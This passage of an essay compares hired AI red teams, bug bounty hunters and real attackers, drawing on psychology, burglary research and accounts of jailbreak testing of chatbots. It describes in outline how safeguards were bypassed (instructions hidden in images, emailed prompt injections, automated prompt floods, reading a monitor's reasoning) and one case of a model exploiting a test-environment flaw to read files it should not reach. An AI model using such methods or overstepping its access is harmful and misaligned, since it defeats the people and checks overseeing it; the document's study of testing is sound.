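### The search for flaws

The information-search experiment comes closer to attacking a system, because it concerns what people choose to look at. Testers who share the developers' belief that a model is safe may pick tests it is likely to pass. If the results of Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey also apply to AI testing, telling these testers to act as adversaries should help somewhat, but including people who really expect the model to fail should help more.

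The analogy is imperfect because the groups in that experiment were checking their own decision, while an outside red team has no preferred option to defend and may be rewarded for finding fault. The researchers also measured how evenly people searched, but a red team can ignore all the evidence that a model is safe and still do its job well. Its more likely problem is a fixed idea about where the flaws are, so the useful disagreement may be among testers who expect different failures.

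How seriously people take the role could also matter. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, Nemeth distinguishes ten minutes of devil's advocacy from an exercise in which people spend several days writing out why their own decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks the longer exercise is about as close to authentic dissent as people can get without a real dissenter. The 2001 experiments didn't test the longer exercise, but Nemeth's view is encouraging for red teams, because the exercise is supposed to improve the thinking of the person doing the arguing, and on a red team that person has to think of the attack.

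Some flaws may also resemble hidden profiles. By Meta's account, the Instagram flaw was in separate code behind the support assistant. Someone who knew only that the assistant could start an email change, or only how the code handled addresses, might have seen nothing wrong. It is unclear whether knowledge was divided this way at Meta, but dividing a system among specialists makes such gaps likely. The pilot-selection results suggest that testers who argue about where the weakness lies have a better chance of combining what they know to find it, even if all of them start out wrong. They would have a harder task than the students, who together held all the necessary facts and knew there was a right answer.

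## Does wanting to find a flaw make people better at finding it?

People tend to examine a claim more closely when they hope it is false. Psychologists call this motivated scepticism, and it could give a malicious attacker an advantage over a hired tester with the same skills and tools. The attacker wants the system to fail and may therefore keep looking after the tester is satisfied.

### When people stop looking

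Peter Ditto and David Lopez published three experiments on this question in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes one in which the researchers told participants that a saliva test would detect a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and watched it. People who got bad news took longer to accept the result as final than people who got good news and were more likely to repeat the test.

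In another experiment, described by Decision Science News, participants judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. Those who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

The same thing could happen when people test a chatbot. A developer who watches it refuse twenty harmful requests has the result they hoped for and may well stop testing, while a fraudster would be disappointed by the same refusals and have a reason to try again. But Ditto and Lopez measured how long people looked, not whether looking longer helped them find anything, and a company can get its testers to look longer by paying for more days.

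### A rule and its exceptions

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested whether wanting to find a flaw also helps people look in the right place. They used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides read E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to decide which cards you need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side.

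The correct answer is E and 7, the only two cards that could break the rule. An odd number on the back of the E would break it, and so would a vowel on the back of the 7. The K doesn't matter because the rule covers only vowels. The 4 doesn't matter either, because the rule allows both vowels and consonants to have even numbers. In a typical study, about 20% of people get this right, and the usual mistakes are to add the 4 and leave out the 7.

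Safety testing has the same structure. Suppose a developer claims that if a request is harmful, the chatbot refuses it. Checking whether the chatbot refuses harmful requests is like turning over the E. Checking whether refused requests really were harmful is like turning over the 4, and it can't disprove the claim. Somebody also has to search the answers the chatbot gave for harm, which is like turning over the 7. The Instagram hijacking would have been among those answers, since Meta's assistant did what the hijackers asked.

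Dawson and colleagues gave 44 Cornell undergraduates a questionnaire that classed each as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions were. The students then chose two of four cards to check a claim that everyone of one type in a supposed study of monks and rabbis had died early. Of the students whose own type was said to die early, 46% chose the right pair. Only 10% of the others did, fewer than the one in six expected from random guessing.

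The second experiment used stereotypes and let 80 students choose as many cards as they liked. Among students testing a negative stereotype about their own group, such as women testing "all women are bad drivers", 52% found the right cards, compared with 16% of everyone else. Familiarity with the stereotype can't explain this, because students testing a flattering stereotype about their own group did no better than the rest. In both experiments nearly everyone chose the equivalent of the E, so the improvement came from noticing the equivalent of the 7.

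These effects are large, but the samples were small. A later study, *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along*, used a variant of the puzzle with claims about the 2012 US presidential election. It found that the effect of people's political preferences depended on which candidate a claim favoured and on whether people saw the claim before or after the vote.

For red teams, the obvious comparison is with people who are merely told to look for exceptions. Dawson and colleagues review several earlier experiments that gave such instructions, including some that asked participants to think like a police officer looking for lawbreakers. The gains were usually modest. When one pair of researchers combined these instructions with background information that made the rule look suspicious, about 35% of participants chose correctly. That is lower than the 46% and 52% among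 students who felt threatened, but the materials and participants differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much wanting to find a flaw adds to being told to look for one.

An experiment from 1991 came closer to role-play by telling people to imagine they were buying a car. Among those testing the rule that buyers of one make are always dissatisfied, 64% chose the "satisfied buyer" card, which could disprove it. Among those testing the rule that buyers are always satisfied, only 27% chose the card that could disprove it, "unsatisfied buyer". The difference may be evidence that an imagined goal can have the same effect as a real one, or it may only reflect a preference for pleasant cards. Dawson and colleagues argue that people tend to pick the "satisfied buyer" card whichever rule they are testing.

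Offering money for the right answer hardly helps. It tends to produce people who try hard and still fail, apparently because they want to be correct and have no preference about what the correct answer is. (A bounty works differently, since it pays only those who show that the rule is false.)

Participants in these experiments could see all four cards and only had to recognise the useful ones, whereas someone attacking an AI system must first think of what to test. Dawson and colleagues don't claim that their sceptical students became better reasoners or would do better on a more abstract version of the puzzle. The students probably thought "this can't be right", and that thought guided their choice of cards. A tester who knows that the useful evidence is among the answers a chatbot gives without refusing can look there without feeling threatened.

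### Judging one's own arguments

People are also easier on their own reasoning than on other people's, as Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They recruited 237 people online to solve five short logic problems and write an argument for each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and an argument for a different answer, supposedly from another participant. On one problem, the reminder showed an answer they hadn't given, and the argument was their own from a few minutes earlier.

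About half of the participants (53%) said afterwards that they had noticed, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject their arguments for wrong answers (66%) than for right ones (41%).

A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether they were equally critical when writing their own arguments. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, so writing the argument barely helped them tell good answers from bad. Later they saw the same arguments presented as a stranger's. Those who didn't notice the arguments were their own rejected 69% of the bad ones and 43% of the good ones.

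Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the people who noticed the trick tended to be the better reasoners. Some of those who missed it may not have been paying much attention to the problems or their own answers. If so, the result may apply less to careful professionals.

Participants in these experiments had nothing to gain from the argument being wrong. They became stricter because they believed that someone else had written it and that their own answer was different. An outside tester who starts out believing that a safeguard doesn't work is in a similar position, and should judge it more strictly than its designer does, even without malice. But testers will presumably be lenient about their own conclusions, such as a belief that they have covered every way of stealing an account. They are less likely to fool themselves about whether a single attack worked, because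 the system's response usually shows this.

### Debaters who draw a side

If desire and disagreement help people find flaws, an organiser would want to create them by assigning roles. The best evidence on whether this works comes from competitive debating, where organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and filled in a survey just before speaking.

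The survey asked debaters to do three things. First, they estimated the probability that a factual statement was true, where its being true would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, for instance, the statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, the zone of passport-free travel. Second, they estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win in most of the other rooms, which measures confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking. Third, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The researchers rewarded accuracy on the first two tasks.

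After fifteen minutes of preparation, the factual beliefs of debaters on the two sides differed by about 7 percentage points, and their confidence by about 6, each in the direction of the side they had drawn. Debaters told to oppose a motion shifted about as much as those told to support it. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't close either gap, and most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day.

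The effect is small. If debaters on the side that a statement helps think it is 57% likely to be true, their opponents put it at about 50%. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the average effect was about a fifth of the size found in earlier laboratory studies. More experienced debaters showed roughly half as much bias on the facts as less experienced ones, but just as much in their confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference.

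Part of the explanation seems to be that people given a side think mostly of arguments for it. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and then didn't correct for their uneven search. A tester who spends a week collecting reasons why a model is unsafe may come to believe it in the same way. That belief would be useful if it keeps the tester searching, but it could also lead them to exaggerate the findings.

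The charity question comes closest to measuring what debaters wanted rather than what they believed. Their assigned side had no statistically significant effect on their donations before the debate and a small effect afterwards, about a fifth of one step on a nine-step scale. So the role affected their beliefs much more than their donations. The debaters badly wanted to win, but that desire came from the competition and its prestige. A tester on a fixed salary could receive the same kind of role without any comparable reason to care.

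The competitions also allow a rough comparison between sincere and assigned adversaries, because some debaters happened to draw the side that their earlier factual beliefs favoured. Judges gave them very slightly higher scores, a difference that was only marginally significant. At least in this setting, skilled people could argue almost as well for a side their beliefs had not favoured. But the judges were scoring persuasive speeches, and a chatbot's defences may not fail for the same reasons that a judge is persuaded.

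### Acting an opponent and imagining one

An assigned adversary doesn't have to want what the real one wants if playing the part leads to the same choices. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, opens one paper with an example from 1999, when the government there split its state electricity generator into three competing businesses. Executives at a private rival, Contact Energy, played managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The results were so different from what the executives expected of the market that the executives ignored them. A Contact Energy manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future", and that ignoring it had been costly.

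That is one manager's recollection, but Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, also compared three ways of forecasting decisions in six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Some participants read a description of the conflict and picked the most likely outcome from a short list. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, did the same by email. Others acted the conflict out, and their group's decision counted as a forecast. In one of the conflicts, nurses went on strike after management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Five people played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They read their own role before reading about the situation, then negotiated for up to about an hour.

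The percentage of correct forecasts for each conflict was as follows.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A manufacturer's proposal to a distributor | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| A steel company's investment decision | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
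| A drug company's board and users of its drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Most of the role-players were students, with no stake in the outcome and no special knowledge of the conflict. They still reproduced the real decision more than twice as often as chance. The game theorists beat them only on the drug company case, where everyone played a board member and there was no opposing side. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a comment on the study, notes that game theorists did no better than chance on the conflicts where people with opposing roles interacted. Without the drug company case, game theorists were right 28% of the time on average, and role-play was right 61% of the time.

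*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) again found an advantage for role-play, across eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. Role-players were right 62% of the time, game theorists 31%, and students using their own judgement 32%.

Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that neither collaboration nor expertise appeared to affect accuracy. This suggests that the role-players' success didn't come simply from working in groups.

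Thinking hard about the other side doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. Postgraduate students at a naval school, whom the researchers counted as experts, and second-year university students considered how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, then predicted what would happen. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% by chance. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

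A tester who sits alone and asks what a fraudster would do is closer to the people who only imagined the other side. Attacking a live chatbot adds some interaction, because the tester has to respond to its replies. But a fraud may also involve someone who buys the stolen account, an owner who notices it is missing and staff who try to recover it. A tester who never deals with these people may misjudge which flaws are worth using.

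Green's results concern predicting decisions, which would help a red team find the flaws that real attackers will use, but they are little evidence about inventing attacks. The role-players chose from three to six possible outcomes, one of which had to be right, while no red team can be given a list of attacks that is sure to include the one a criminal will try next year. The conflicts also involved a few people bargaining with one another, whereas many people who attack a chatbot never negotiate with its developer.

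### Burglars and students on the same street

Criminologists have compared real offenders with people pretending to be offenders, which is closer to what red teams do. *New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments*, a small exploratory study from 2015, had former burglars and students each carry out a mock burglary in a real house and in a computer simulation of it. The Psychologist reports that results were similar in both settings, which encouraged the researchers to use simulations for larger studies.

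Comparing burglars with students can't separate the effect of practice at burglary from that of willingness to commit crimes, because burglars have both. In *Learning on the job*, Nee, van Gelder and colleagues therefore added other offenders as a third group. They had 56 experienced burglars in prison, 50 other offenders and 55 non-offenders carry out a mock burglary in a virtual neighbourhood. According to Lab Manager's *Crime Fighting Just Got Easier*, Claire Nee said that the burglars moved around the neighbourhood and processed information in clearly different ways from both other groups. If willingness to break the law explained the difference, the other offenders should have behaved much more like the burglars.

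Meenaghan (2020), in *Expertise, emotion and specialization*, summarises a longer line of such research. Burglars appear to find their way around more efficiently than householders, students, police officers and other offenders. They also notice more of the relevant signs, such as ways in, whether anyone is at home, how visible the house is to neighbours, and how much there may be to steal. The comparison with police officers is striking because they also know a good deal about burglary through their work.

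Everyone in the simulations was an assigned adversary, including the burglars. The researchers told them to burgle a simulated house, and they could keep nothing they took. The burglars still differed from the other participants without that reward, so the difference probably came from something they had learned rather than from a desire for the goods.

Burglars also seem to stay cautious in a simulation. *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars* (van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues, 2020) reports a virtual-reality experiment with 181 imprisoned burglars and 172 students. The burglars were deterred by ordinary people who might notice them, even though no virtual neighbour could get them arrested. Red teamers who have never had to worry about getting caught may report routes that a real thief would avoid and miss the dull, quiet ones a thief prefers.

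The researchers couldn't assign people at random to years of burglary, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Perhaps people who are already good at reading a street are more likely to take up burglary and stay with it. All the burglars in the two larger experiments were also in prison, and burglars who are never caught may be more skilled.

The simulations also don't rule out a slower effect of motive. Burglars presumably became skilled because they wanted money and kept burgling to get it, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't detect an effect that builds up over ten years. If skill at attacking AI develops the same way, a salaried tester who has spent two years attacking chatbots may resemble an experienced criminal more than a newcomer with a grudge does.

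## What do hired red teams find in AI systems, and what do they miss?

Some professional testers now get years of practice at attacking chatbots. In the system card (a public safety report) for its model GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes outside firms that return for successive launches, learning how its safeguards work and refining their attacks. These firms are still assigned adversaries, because OpenAI chooses what they attack.

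### From brief to report

According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's own staff usually make the initial choice of risks to test, based on what they expect the model to be able to do and where earlier models caused trouble. Ideally, they pair each risk area with a question about what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who would cause it. They then recruit outside testers with relevant expertise. Testing GPT-4 required scientists and security specialists, while testing the image generator DALL-E 3 required people who knew about misinformation and bias.

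Staff also decide which version the testers get. Testing a model without safeguards gives early warning of what it might do, but that model is harder to use and behaves differently from the product customers will see. Testing the finished product is more realistic, but the public is already using it by then.

Testers' instructions typically cover the model, its safeguards, the priority risks and how to record a finding. For exploratory work, OpenAI often lets testers try whatever they like. Testers record the prompt, the reply, the type of harm and a severity rating for each finding. Staff then check whether the reply broke a company policy, and sometimes find that no policy covers it. They can also turn the best prompts into an automatic test for later models.

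This routine has caught real problems. Testers of an early version of DALL-E found a class of substitute words that got sexual images past its defences, which OpenAI then strengthened before launch. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering.

The 2024 survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six exercises and found that organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they paid expert testers.

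### Anthropic's crowdworkers

One of the best-documented early red teams consisted mostly of people paid to do small online tasks. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 people in the United States for the AI company Anthropic. Each worker held short conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. After every message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations.

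The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated roughly 35% of them successful. They didn't know that the assistant ran on four types of model, some harder to attack than others.

- The plain model had only one sample conversation to imitate and no other protection.
- The prompted model had 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It was no harder to attack than the plain model.
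- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies, a second model scored them for harm, and the worker saw only the two least harmful. This type was the hardest to attack, perhaps because it tended to be evasive.
- The researchers trained the last type, by reinforcement learning, to earn good scores from the second model. Its larger versions gave less harmful replies by that model's scoring, although the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

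The result for the prompted model surprised the researchers, because the sample conversations had seemed to make a model much less toxic in an earlier test with a fixed list of prompts. They thought those prompts might have been less adversarial than their workers' conversations. If so, even a cheap human red team can find a weakness that a standard test misses.

About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were much more effective than others. A few saved effort by writing one insulting request as a template and changing only its target. The pay scheme encouraged this by paying workers for completing conversations rather than for finding serious flaws. Yet Ganguli and colleagues found that the workers generally enjoyed the task and felt motivated by a mission to make AI less harmful, so a sincere wish to help doesn't necessarily stop people from responding to how they are paid.

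The 35% figure is also uncertain. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, and they and the original attackers often disagreed about which had succeeded (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement). Some attacks involved questions about explosives or drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether the workers had the expertise to judge the answers.

The crowd workers also missed some kinds of attack. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found that the reinforcement-learning model would produce offensive material when they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the workers' data contained no attacks of this type. Malice can't explain why the staff found it, because neither group wanted to do harm. The staff presumably knew the models better and weren't trying to finish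 five conversations for a fee.

### Whole products and simple attacks

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by the AI red team that Microsoft set up in 2018. The team starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as the theft of private data, and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. It also chooses a person to imitate, such as a scammer who emails a prompt injection to make the victim's AI assistant display a malicious link.

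Red teams also imitate users who mean no harm. Testers have posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot responds, and have asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses to see which gender it gave each. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker forces it out.

They report that simple attacks often work as well as mathematical ones that need full access to the model, and sometimes better. One model usually refused to produce illegal content when testers asked in text, but often complied when they put the instructions in an image. In another operation, the fault was outside the AI, as in the Instagram case. The product used outdated video-processing software, which could have let an attacker reach internal systems.

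The evidence comes from the red team itself, which chose the five cases it describes in detail. The paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues is good evidence that hired testers can think about whole systems and simple methods, but it doesn't report how often they find a flaw before a criminal does, or how often outsiders later found something the team had missed.

### Weeks of testing, hours to break in

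By 2026 developers were hiring specialists to test the most dangerous subjects. Starting on June 3, 2026, four private firms spent more than a month searching GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology. Unlike real attackers, they could read the reasoning of the monitor that checks conversations and immediately see how OpenAI's filters had classified each attempt. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything the firms found.

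The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had similar access and could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

The institute had a similar experience with the previous model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team, led by Xander Davies, using software to send another model thousands of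 prompts until the model explained how to make a lethal mixture.

Jailbreaks used to take less than six hours. According to MLex (2025), the institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and could still jailbreak all of them, but doing so took 40 times longer than two years before.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports a more reassuring result for GPT-5.6 in a comparison of four models under identical conditions. The testers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, below an estimated cost of $14,000, but they jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. This doesn't necessarily contradict the institute's result, because the institute had privileged access and OpenAI was still changing the safeguards between its rounds of testing.

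Results for the next model were similarly split, this time between OpenAI and the firms it had brought in. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private firms found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria, which required an attack to get past the policies without making the model much less capable. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and it took steps to block them. One part of this work used computing equivalent to 200,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip. OpenAI's staff could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's jailbreaks would have met the criteria set for the outside firms, so the firms may have missed less than the contrast suggests.

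All these testers were assigned to play adversaries, but they reached different verdicts on the same models. One hired team's failure to find anything is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, even setting aside what a criminal would do differently. The disagreements also make it harder to blame a hired team's failure on its lack of malice, because another team with no more malice but better access may succeed.

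### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argues that when companies and governments present red teaming as an answer to every risk from AI, it comes close to security theatre, a display of precaution that makes people feel safer without protecting them much. The paper doesn't call red teaming useless, and it acknowledges that companies may do effective work in private.

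One complaint about hired red teams is that their briefs are too narrow. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a leader of the UK institute's red team describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes this to developers focusing on a small set of dangerous requests. That may be a sensible priority, but a buyer who saw only the biology result would overestimate the time needed to break the model on other harms by a factor of about thirty.

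Standard test material can also narrow what red teams look for. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Nineteen worked on single-message attacks, although a real user can keep talking. The researchers concluded that such work tends to overlook who is using a model and in what setting. Fifteen interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, so hired teams may do better.

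Hired red teams may also miss problems because their engagements are short. In the six exercises, crowdworkers had around 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. Specialists had more freedom, and two of the models were tested for six or seven months before release. This concern applies less to the month-long engagements of 2026, and the institute's results suggest that skilled testers with good access may need only hours.

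Red teams' dependence on the developer is harder to fix. The developer generally chooses the testers, the version they attack and the standard for a serious finding, and it may also judge the result. When an outside partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have reached, Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated its severity as low. That rating may be right, but it came from the company selling the model. All six exercises in the 2024 paper found harmful behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Perhaps the flaws were fixable, but the paper suggests another possible explanation, which is that internal teams have a conflict of interest and external teams often can't stop a release.

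There is also no agreed way to report results. Organisers published examples of harmful output from only three of the six exercises, and it was often hard to tell whether they had fixed the problems. OpenAI's description of the four firms' work on GPT-5.6 gives a start date and an approximate length but not the number of testers or hours, so readers can't compare the effort with anyone else's. Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that most organisations have strong reasons not to share such findings. Outsiders who find a jailbreak uninvited lack effective channels for reporting it, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

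### What an invitation makes possible

These criticisms are mostly about how companies organise and use red teaming. The same paper found that in every case, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Hired teams also have some advantages that an uninvited attacker would struggle to match.

One advantage of hired red teams is expert knowledge. Microsoft found that AI models could judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so it brought in specialists. OpenAI asked scientists to examine how well its o1 models could plan biological experiments. A malicious novice might get a dangerous-looking answer and not know whether it was correct. Ahmad and colleagues expect this work to get harder, because testers will need to know more as models improve.

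Giving testers early access lets a developer fix a flaw before anyone can exploit it. For example, Anthropic had staff and outsiders attack Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards and reported the results in the model's system card. But a developer may change a model after the test, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that old findings may not apply to the new version.

Hired testers can also work openly on subjects that would get other people into trouble. To learn whether a model will help with a biological weapon, somebody has to ask it, and a hired tester has permission to ask. The company can control who sees a dangerous answer or a new jailbreak.

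That permission makes the test less realistic in one respect. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of misuse, but Ahmad and colleagues note that pre-release versions may lack this enforcement. A hired team may therefore report an attack that a criminal could use only briefly before losing the account, and may overlook ways to avoid a ban. OpenAI's list of threats for GPT-6 Astra includes people who split a harmful job into innocent-looking steps across several accounts, and a tester whose account is never at risk has little reason to try that.

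## What do bounties and prize competitions find?

A developer that hires a red team chooses the attackers and pays them even if they find nothing. A bug bounty lets anyone try but pays only for valid flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) reports that the browser company Netscape pioneered bug bounties in 1995. Most of the evidence about bounties therefore comes from ordinary software.

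### What two browsers got for their money

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined about three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome bounties, or roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox bounties, or $3,000 each. Bounty hunters found 28% of the repaired flaws listed in Chrome's security notices over this period, and 24% of those in Firefox's.

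The researchers, quoted in Network Computing, put the average cost of bounties at $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 for one developer on a browser security team. So each company learned of a quarter of its known flaws for about what one more employee would have cost. SecurityWeek reports that the study estimated bounties overall to be between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts.

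Part of this saving comes from the hunters' unpaid work. A hunter who searches for a month and finds nothing costs the company nothing, whereas an employee would still draw a salary. Finifter and colleagues found that bounties usually don't pay as well as a full-time job, and that most people who received a reward had received only one. Their figures show that bounties are cheap for the company. But nobody counted the hours, so the figures don't show that a hunter finds more flaws per hour than an employee.

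### Staff, hunters and criminals

Atefi and colleagues compared the flaws themselves, using 25,358 valid security reports about Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code, and 6,066 about Firefox. Outsiders submitted 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. The researchers also identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had used against real targets.

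This allows a rough comparison between employees, attackers paid by result and malicious attackers. The comparison is clearest in the share of flaws that affected a stable release, which ordinary people use, rather than a development version used mainly by testers.

| Share affecting a stable release | Staff reports | Outside reports | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 50% | 79% | 100% |
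| Firefox | 46% | 58% | 89% |

In both browsers, outsiders' reports fall between staff reports and the flaws that attackers exploited. The exploited flaws were also more serious. In Chromium, 71% were high severity, compared with 45% of outside reports. In Firefox, 63% were critical, compared with 26% of outside reports.

Part of the staff's job is to catch flaws before a release, so they report more of them in development versions. A criminal gains little from attacking a version that hardly anyone runs. The differences between the groups therefore shouldn't be read as a scale of motivation. The sample of exploited flaws is also small, and it covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Still, the comparison suggests that hunters don't automatically look where criminals look. Atefi and colleagues recommend changing the rewards so that hunters search those places more.

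The overlap was greater for the type of flaw. Attackers most often exploited errors that let the browser go outside the bounds of its memory. These were also the most common type in outsiders' reports on Firefox and the second most common in those on Chromium. But the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often appeared in relatively few outside reports.

Repairing the flaws that bounty hunters find seems to deprive attackers of some flaws they could have used. Some security researchers have questioned whether finding flaws in advance helps at all, because a repair will seldom hinder a criminal if two people hardly ever find the same flaw. Atefi and colleagues tested this by counting how often a second person independently reported a flaw that someone had already reported. This happened to about 9% of the flaws in the stable releases of each browser. The figure would probably be higher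 if companies didn't repair flaws, since a repair ends the chance of a second discovery.

Second discoveries of a flaw also tended to come soon after the first and were rare after that. The researchers take this as a sign that a limited number of flaws are quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

### Many people who each find a little

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. The number of flaws found in a programme grew in proportion to the number of hunters raised to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many flaws, and one with ten times as many hunters found about 12.6 times as many.

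But each hunter found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues explain this with an older theory of software testing, in which every tester has slightly different skills and habits and so tries things that others wouldn't. Once testers have tried what comes naturally to them, they struggle to find more. If so, a company would gain more from a new tester than from another month of the same tester's time.

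The figures may overstate the value of adding people. A large website has more flaws to find and may attract more hunters for that reason. The data also came from rewards that companies had paid, so the count of hunters probably leaves out people who searched and found nothing. A company that recruits a hundred more people will get some who find nothing.

Many hunters also move on to newer programmes, where the expected payoff is higher. The number of flaws found each week fell after a programme's launch, and by the tenth week it was about 40% of the first week's number. Companies paid more on average for later finds, but not enough to make up for the difficulty. The researchers estimated that a hunter's expected payoff from pursuing a tenth flaw in the same programme was only about a third of the payoff from pursuing the first. In their simplest model, each new launch on the platform was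 associated with about one fewer report a month at every existing programme.

Some criminals behave this way too. A thief who can use anyone's account will go wherever accounts are easiest to steal. But a spy who wants one company's secrets can't get them by breaking into another company, and so has a reason to keep trying long after a bounty hunter would have left. Bounty hunters are therefore poor stand-ins for such a spy. A salaried team may be better, since its employer can tell it to keep working on the same system after the easy flaws are gone.

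### What hunters want and what money changes

Bounty hunters say they want more than money. When 159 of them rated the benefits of the work, money came first, followed by learning and enjoyment. Reputation ranked near the bottom, and free merchandise came last. Among 24 hunters who were interviewed, eight said something else mattered more than payment. One sometimes looked for programmes that paid nothing, because flaws were easier to find there. Many attackers who are paid by result are therefore partly self-motivated, and would presumably do some of this work unpaid.

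People may not know or admit what motivates them, so it helps to see how they respond when rewards change. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using Google's records of 957 flaws found by 487 people.

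By their estimate, doubling the average payment would bring only about 20% more flaws overall. But flaws found in Google's most sensitive systems rose from 0.33 a month to 3.33, or about six in the 18 months before the change in rewards and 20 in the six months after. Two other Google programmes that kept their rewards the same showed no significant change.

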